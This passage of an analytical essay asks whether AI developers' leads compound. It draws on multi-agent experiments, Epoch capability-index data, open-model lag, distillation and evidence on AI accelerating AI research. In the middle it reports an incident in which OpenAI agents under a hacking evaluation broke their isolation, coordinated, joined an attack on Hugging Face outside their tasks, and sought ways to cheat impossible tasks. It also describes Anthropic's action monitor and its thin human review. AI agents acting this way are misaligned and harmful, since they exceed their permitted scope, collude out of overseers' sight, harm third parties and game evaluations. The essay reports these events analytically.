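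More attempts bring more discoveries in Hoffman's tournament, but a developer with 235,000 copies of an AI model gets far fewer than 235,000 different ideas if most copies try similar things. The developer can give them different instructions or information, but their shared training still limits how much their ideas differ.

### Sharing a model and sharing a goal

Two copies of an AI model can have the same training and still pursue different goals. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which three identical copies of Claude were given contradictory tasks on the same program. Identical copies that serve rival companies could be in a similar position.

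Agents can also share a goal and still fail to coordinate. In *CooperBench*, most pairs failed, even though both agents needed the combined program to work and often used the same model. Someone who worries that thousands of copies will act together has to show both that they would want the same thing and that they could organise themselves to get it.

Anthropic also studied larger groups. According to *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, it put 45 agents in a shared environment with a forum and found that they did much better on work that was easy to divide. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for the whole group.

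### Two large groups in practice

Anthropic now runs far more agents than any of these experiments used. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures the company released in September.

This shows that a developer can already put a very large number of copies to work, but not that the copies work as a single team, since many may be doing unrelated jobs for different employees. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area of research that Anthropic measured. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed in August, which is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month.

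In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without permission. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

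Many agents were no longer active on the message board when the attack took place, so these numbers do not show that 500 agents refused. Of the 533 agents that were active at that point and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

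The agents weren't all copies of one model, but OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. Shared circumstances may therefore matter as much as shared training when agents adopt a common goal.

The agents coordinated impressively in some ways. A few handed out work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But agents also duplicated each other's work and got into conflicts, and by the end of the period investigated they hadn't found the general method of cheating they were looking for. The investigators had to use AI agents, which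 were often unreliable, to read most of the records, so the finer details of who did what are less certain.

This group seems to have cooperated much better than the pairs in *CooperBench*, probably in part because its models were newer. The work was also different, since an agent that discovers something useful can post it for hundreds of others, while two programmers have to make every part of their code fit together. Large groups of agents may therefore become good at searching for weaknesses or testing many ideas long before they can build something complicated together.

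### What still slows expansion

The supply of trained people set the pace for Peter the Great, while the supply of chips sets it for an AI developer. Epoch estimates OpenAI's spending on computing at $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. If hardware kept growing at that rate and nothing else changed, the number of copies of a model that OpenAI could run would increase tenfold in about three years. Cheaper or smaller models could shorten that considerably. No early modern state could have multiplied its skilled officers by ten so quickly, and the new copies would be as skilled as the originals.

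Removing this brake helps anyone who has the model file, including a rival that steals it. A rival with equally good hardware could run as many copies, so easy copying favours a leader only while it keeps the model to itself or has more chips.

Copying a model also supplies only the skill that expansion requires. Peter the Great needed timber, cannons and ports as well as shipwrights, and a developer with a million expert AI engineers would still have to wait for people or robots to build its factories.

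A large workforce of AI copies may be no easier to supervise than a distant fleet. European rulers often had trouble controlling captains and governors who were months away by sea. Unlike those rulers, Anthropic can inspect every action its agents take, but its staff look at only about 50 of the most serious cases a week. If copies misbehave together, as the agents did in July, having more of them makes the owner's problem worse.

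The owner keeps control of the hardware as long as the agents can't run anywhere else. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time on July 12, and the attack lost all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. They couldn't establish why the runs ended. Activity then fell sharply, although the attack had also produced little of use to the agents by then.

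## Measurements of leads among AI developers

Running many copies of a model helps its owner pull ahead only while rivals have nothing as good, and recent leaders haven't stayed in front for long. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the leaders with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

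OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

GPT-4 is a fairly good test of whether early leads in AI grow, because we can choose it without knowing how its lead ended. OpenAI had the best model for a year and could reinvest its earnings from it, but still lost the lead. But this is only one case, and the 17 later changes in the lead are harder to interpret than they look.

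### What the changes at the top show

Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models tracks models, not companies, so a company can lead for longer than any one of its models by beating its own record. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, o1 beat it in December, and Google took the record at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, although each of its models led for less than four.

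The lead can also pass from one developer to another because they release models at different times. Suppose two developers make the same progress in their laboratories, and each releases a model every four months. If one releases in January and the other in March, the lead among released models will change every two months, although neither developer is ever ahead in the laboratory.

Some of the changes of leader may also be measurement errors. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so if a new leader appears every seven weeks, it beats the old one by about two points on average. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with a range from 155.4 to 165.8. The scores of two models that took the same tests probably share some errors, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score, but a two-point lead is still small.

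So the turnover shows that several companies are close together, and gives little idea of how close.

### How far behind the followers are

Many of the followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best open models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months. The gap has widened slightly by these estimates, but two estimates that differ by only a month are weak evidence of a trend.

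We can measure a lag like this by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

This measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can be quite different from the leader's lead in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes a similar problem on another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

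The table shows some of the models available at the end of April 2026, with scores from Epoch AI. The last column is calculated on the assumption that each follower improves by 14 points a year.

| Developer and model | Score | Points behind | Months needed to reach the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
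| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 (open) | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

By the same calculation, the average open-model gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months rather than four. Part of the difference may come from measuring the lag in months only on the day an open model appears, since closed models keep improving until the next open model appears.

Other tests also suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Open models are probably four to eight months behind, depending on the task.

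According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American, although the companies at the top keep changing places. An average and a range cannot show whether the national lead is growing.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn a lot from what developers publish. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained its R1 reasoning model and let anyone download the model. A developer that read the paper could skip many of the experiments DeepSeek had needed. The largest American companies now publish less about their best models, so rivals probably learn from them more slowly.

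Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that ended GPT-4's lead. In 2025, Meta hired researchers from several of its rivals for a new laboratory, and by April 2026 a Meta model ranked fourth in the table. We can't tell how much the new hires contributed to that result. But researchers know which ideas failed as well as which worked, and companies rarely publish their failures.

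A rival can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique developers call distillation. The rival sends the leader's model many problems, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. It doesn't need the leader's model file or training methods. DeepSeek used this technique on its own R1 to train much smaller models. The leader can ban rivals from doing this, look for suspicious accounts, and hide the model's reasoning. Keeping the model off the market protects it most reliably, but then the leader earns nothing from customers.

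Finally, a follower can spend as much as the leader. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI developers pay for their work largely with money from investors. A company in third place can therefore buy as many chips as the leader if investors think it has a good chance of winning. If investors became less generous, developers would have to rely on revenue from customers, and the leader could outspend everyone else.

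Some followers have needed much less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2, against GPT-5's 150.0. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency gains across the field would have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 1.5 to 3 in that time. Copying might explain some of the remaining difference, and so might errors in the estimates, since Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

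### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All of these ways of catching up could fail if the leader's own AI made its research much faster. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening comes from the developers themselves.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
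| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Estimates by Anthropic's staff |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to AI coding | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI |
| Speed-up from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' estimates in a METR survey |

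None of these figures measures how fast research is going. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. A hundredfold increase in OpenAI's share is less impressive if the share started out tiny. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed it had made them faster.

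Anthropic has an interest in reporting both impressive figures, which attract investors and customers, and alarming ones, which might bring regulation that it sometimes supports. But it also reports finding no sustained doubling of its progress because of AI.

That is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If Claude took over 26 percent of what the staff used to do, and they spent the saved time on the other 74 percent, they would do about 35 percent more work. That is well short of double, even before subtracting the time they spend supervising Claude.

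Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to speed up without more people or chips. In their model, better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model then helps find even better algorithms.

They assume that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled each year. So after each threefold improvement, developers have needed three times the effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. For the loop to sustain itself, each threefold improvement has to supply that extra effort by producing AI that makes research three times as productive.

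A threefold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 7 points. For a lead to compound, a 7-point gain therefore has to triple research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues express this threshold as a productivity gain of about 15 percent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 7 points would make research a little less than twice as productive, so the loop falls short. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount when experiments also need chips.

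They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough, and it depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, for which they cite estimates from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The next table changes only that rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Points gained on Epoch's index | Needed gain in research productivity | Gain at the rate Anthropic's staff reported |
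|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 7 | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.5 times | 8 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 15 | 3 times | 3.7 times |

In the last row, the loop already sustains itself, but it would not if the real speed-up over those 16 points were only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 8 points did not make research more productive and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain. Seven more points at the recent rate would then make research more than three times as productive, which is enough. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising, so their average is a poor guide to the latest models.

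Epoch AI's index is a check that doesn't rely on what developers say about themselves. On its figures, progress at the frontier sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch links this to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The speedup came before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Since September 2024 the index has risen at a steady rate, although AI was doing a growing share of the research.

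This suggests that AI hasn't yet sped up progress much overall. AI may still be helping, because progress might have slowed without it. Developers were also hiring more people and buying more chips throughout, so it took growing effort to keep the line straight.

### Leads between countries

Two official bodies have used the Great Divergence to discuss which countries will gain from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the American president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause a second divergence. It compares countries on investment, performance and use, and generally ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third.

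The American lead looks very different from one measure to the next.

| Measure (Council of Economic Advisers) | Result |
|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion |
| Computing capacity for AI, May 2025 | United States about 74% of the world total |
| Large AI systems, 2024 | United States 154 of 331 |
| Best models | Israel, seventh among countries, 11 months behind the United States |
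| Visits to ChatGPT, November 2025 | United States 19% of the world total |

The United States has its largest lead in inputs to AI, such as investment and computing capacity. Figures for private investment overstate this lead because they leave out Chinese government spending on AI, which was expected to be about $56 billion in 2025. The figure for computing capacity comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Followers are much closer in model quality, where the Council itself calls the gap "relatively small". AI use is the most widely spread of the three. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, although low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent.

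The Council doesn't really answer its own question, because most of its comparisons give each country's position at a single date and so can't show whether the American lead is compounding. It also leaves out artificial general intelligence, the starting point for the strongest arguments for a compounding lead.

The Council works for a president who has promised to win the AI race, and the paper ends with a long account of how his policies will help. The Council therefore has a reason to present AI as a race that America is winning but could still lose. Most of the paper's numbers come from outside organisations such as Epoch, Stanford and Microsoft, so they are more trustworthy than its claims about policy. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter the White House published in April, opens with almost the same comparison.

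The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more concerned about the countries that are behind in AI. It announced its own report in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025). UNDP thinks AI could widen the gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and the quality of government, because countries start from very different positions. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) lists infrastructure, skills and systems of governance among the things many countries lack.

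On Bolt and van Zanden's figures, western Europe already had about twice East Asia's income per head in 1820. UNDP therefore oversimplifies the history when it says, in an article also called *The Next Great Divergence*, that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800.

Its argument about AI doesn't depend on that date and could be right even if no developer gets far ahead. A country without reliable electricity can't make much use of AI, however many companies offer it. Comin and Mestieri found a similar gap in how intensively countries used earlier technologies. But a shortage of electricity would hold a country back whether or not anyone else was ahead, so a divergence with this cause wouldn't show that leads compound.

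UNDP also has an interest in the answer, because it says the gaps can grow "without strong policy action" and much of its work is advising governments on such action. However, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Schellekens (2025), begins his slides on the report, *The Next Great Divergence*, by warning about forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison expected motion pictures to make books obsolete.

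### Whether short leads rule out compounding

The short leads on Epoch's index are evidence against strong compounding of AI leads, but they do not rule out weaker compounding. If the leading developer had worked at twice its rivals' pace for the past year, it would have gained about 14 points on them, which would have been easy to notice.

Epoch's index can't reliably detect weaker compounding. If a developer's lead made it 10 percent faster than its rivals, it would gain only 1.4 points on them in a year, which is less than the usual gap between one leader and the next.

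Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Epoch, for example, lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research but gives it no score. If a company used its best model to speed up its own research and sold only an older one, its lead could grow for months before public scores showed it.

How much power a developer gains from a higher score also depends on which abilities improved. A few extra points could matter enormously if they included the ability to break into a rival's computers, but very little if they came from better answers to exam questions. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might first get much better at narrow, easily checked work such as improving algorithms, while its other abilities improve more slowly. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead on an index that covers many subjects.

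The most important objection is that the feedback might be weak until AI reaches a certain level and strong afterwards. Leads from 2024 to 2026 would then provide little evidence about leads in 2028. Similarly, in Sytsma's model, leads fade until the feedback becomes stronger than the follower's copying. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that if progress became self-sustaining, companies with only slightly different skills could end up with very different amounts of power.

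Someone who doubts that leads compound can fairly object that this argument fits any outcome. If leads grow, that counts as proof of the theory, and if they don't, AI hasn't reached the threshold yet. People could have made the same excuse in 2023 and could still make it in 2033. The theory is worth taking seriously only if its proponents specify in advance where the threshold is and what should happen when AI crosses it.

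The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is a good start because it gives a number, though developers could measure that number much better than outsiders can. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the others keep the old one. By comparing the two groups' progress, it would learn how much research productivity each extra point adds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial of this kind. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

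Crossing the threshold wouldn't be enough to make a lead compound, because a follower might cross it two months later and stay two months behind. We would also need to know whether the leader is improving faster than its rivals. Independent evaluators could test every developer's best internal model on the same day, several times a year, which would remove the effect of release dates. They could then check whether the developers that were ahead in one round gained more by the next, after allowing for how many chips each had.

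If the leaders started to pull away after the gain per point rose past the threshold, that would support the threshold theory, especially if the developers that relied most on their own AI pulled away first. If the gain stayed well above the threshold for a year or two and leads remained short, either the theory would be wrong or copying would be strong enough to cancel the feedback. Supporters of the theory could no longer say it was too early. If leads grew while the gain per point was still far below the threshold, the likely cause would be something else, such as one company getting most of the chips.
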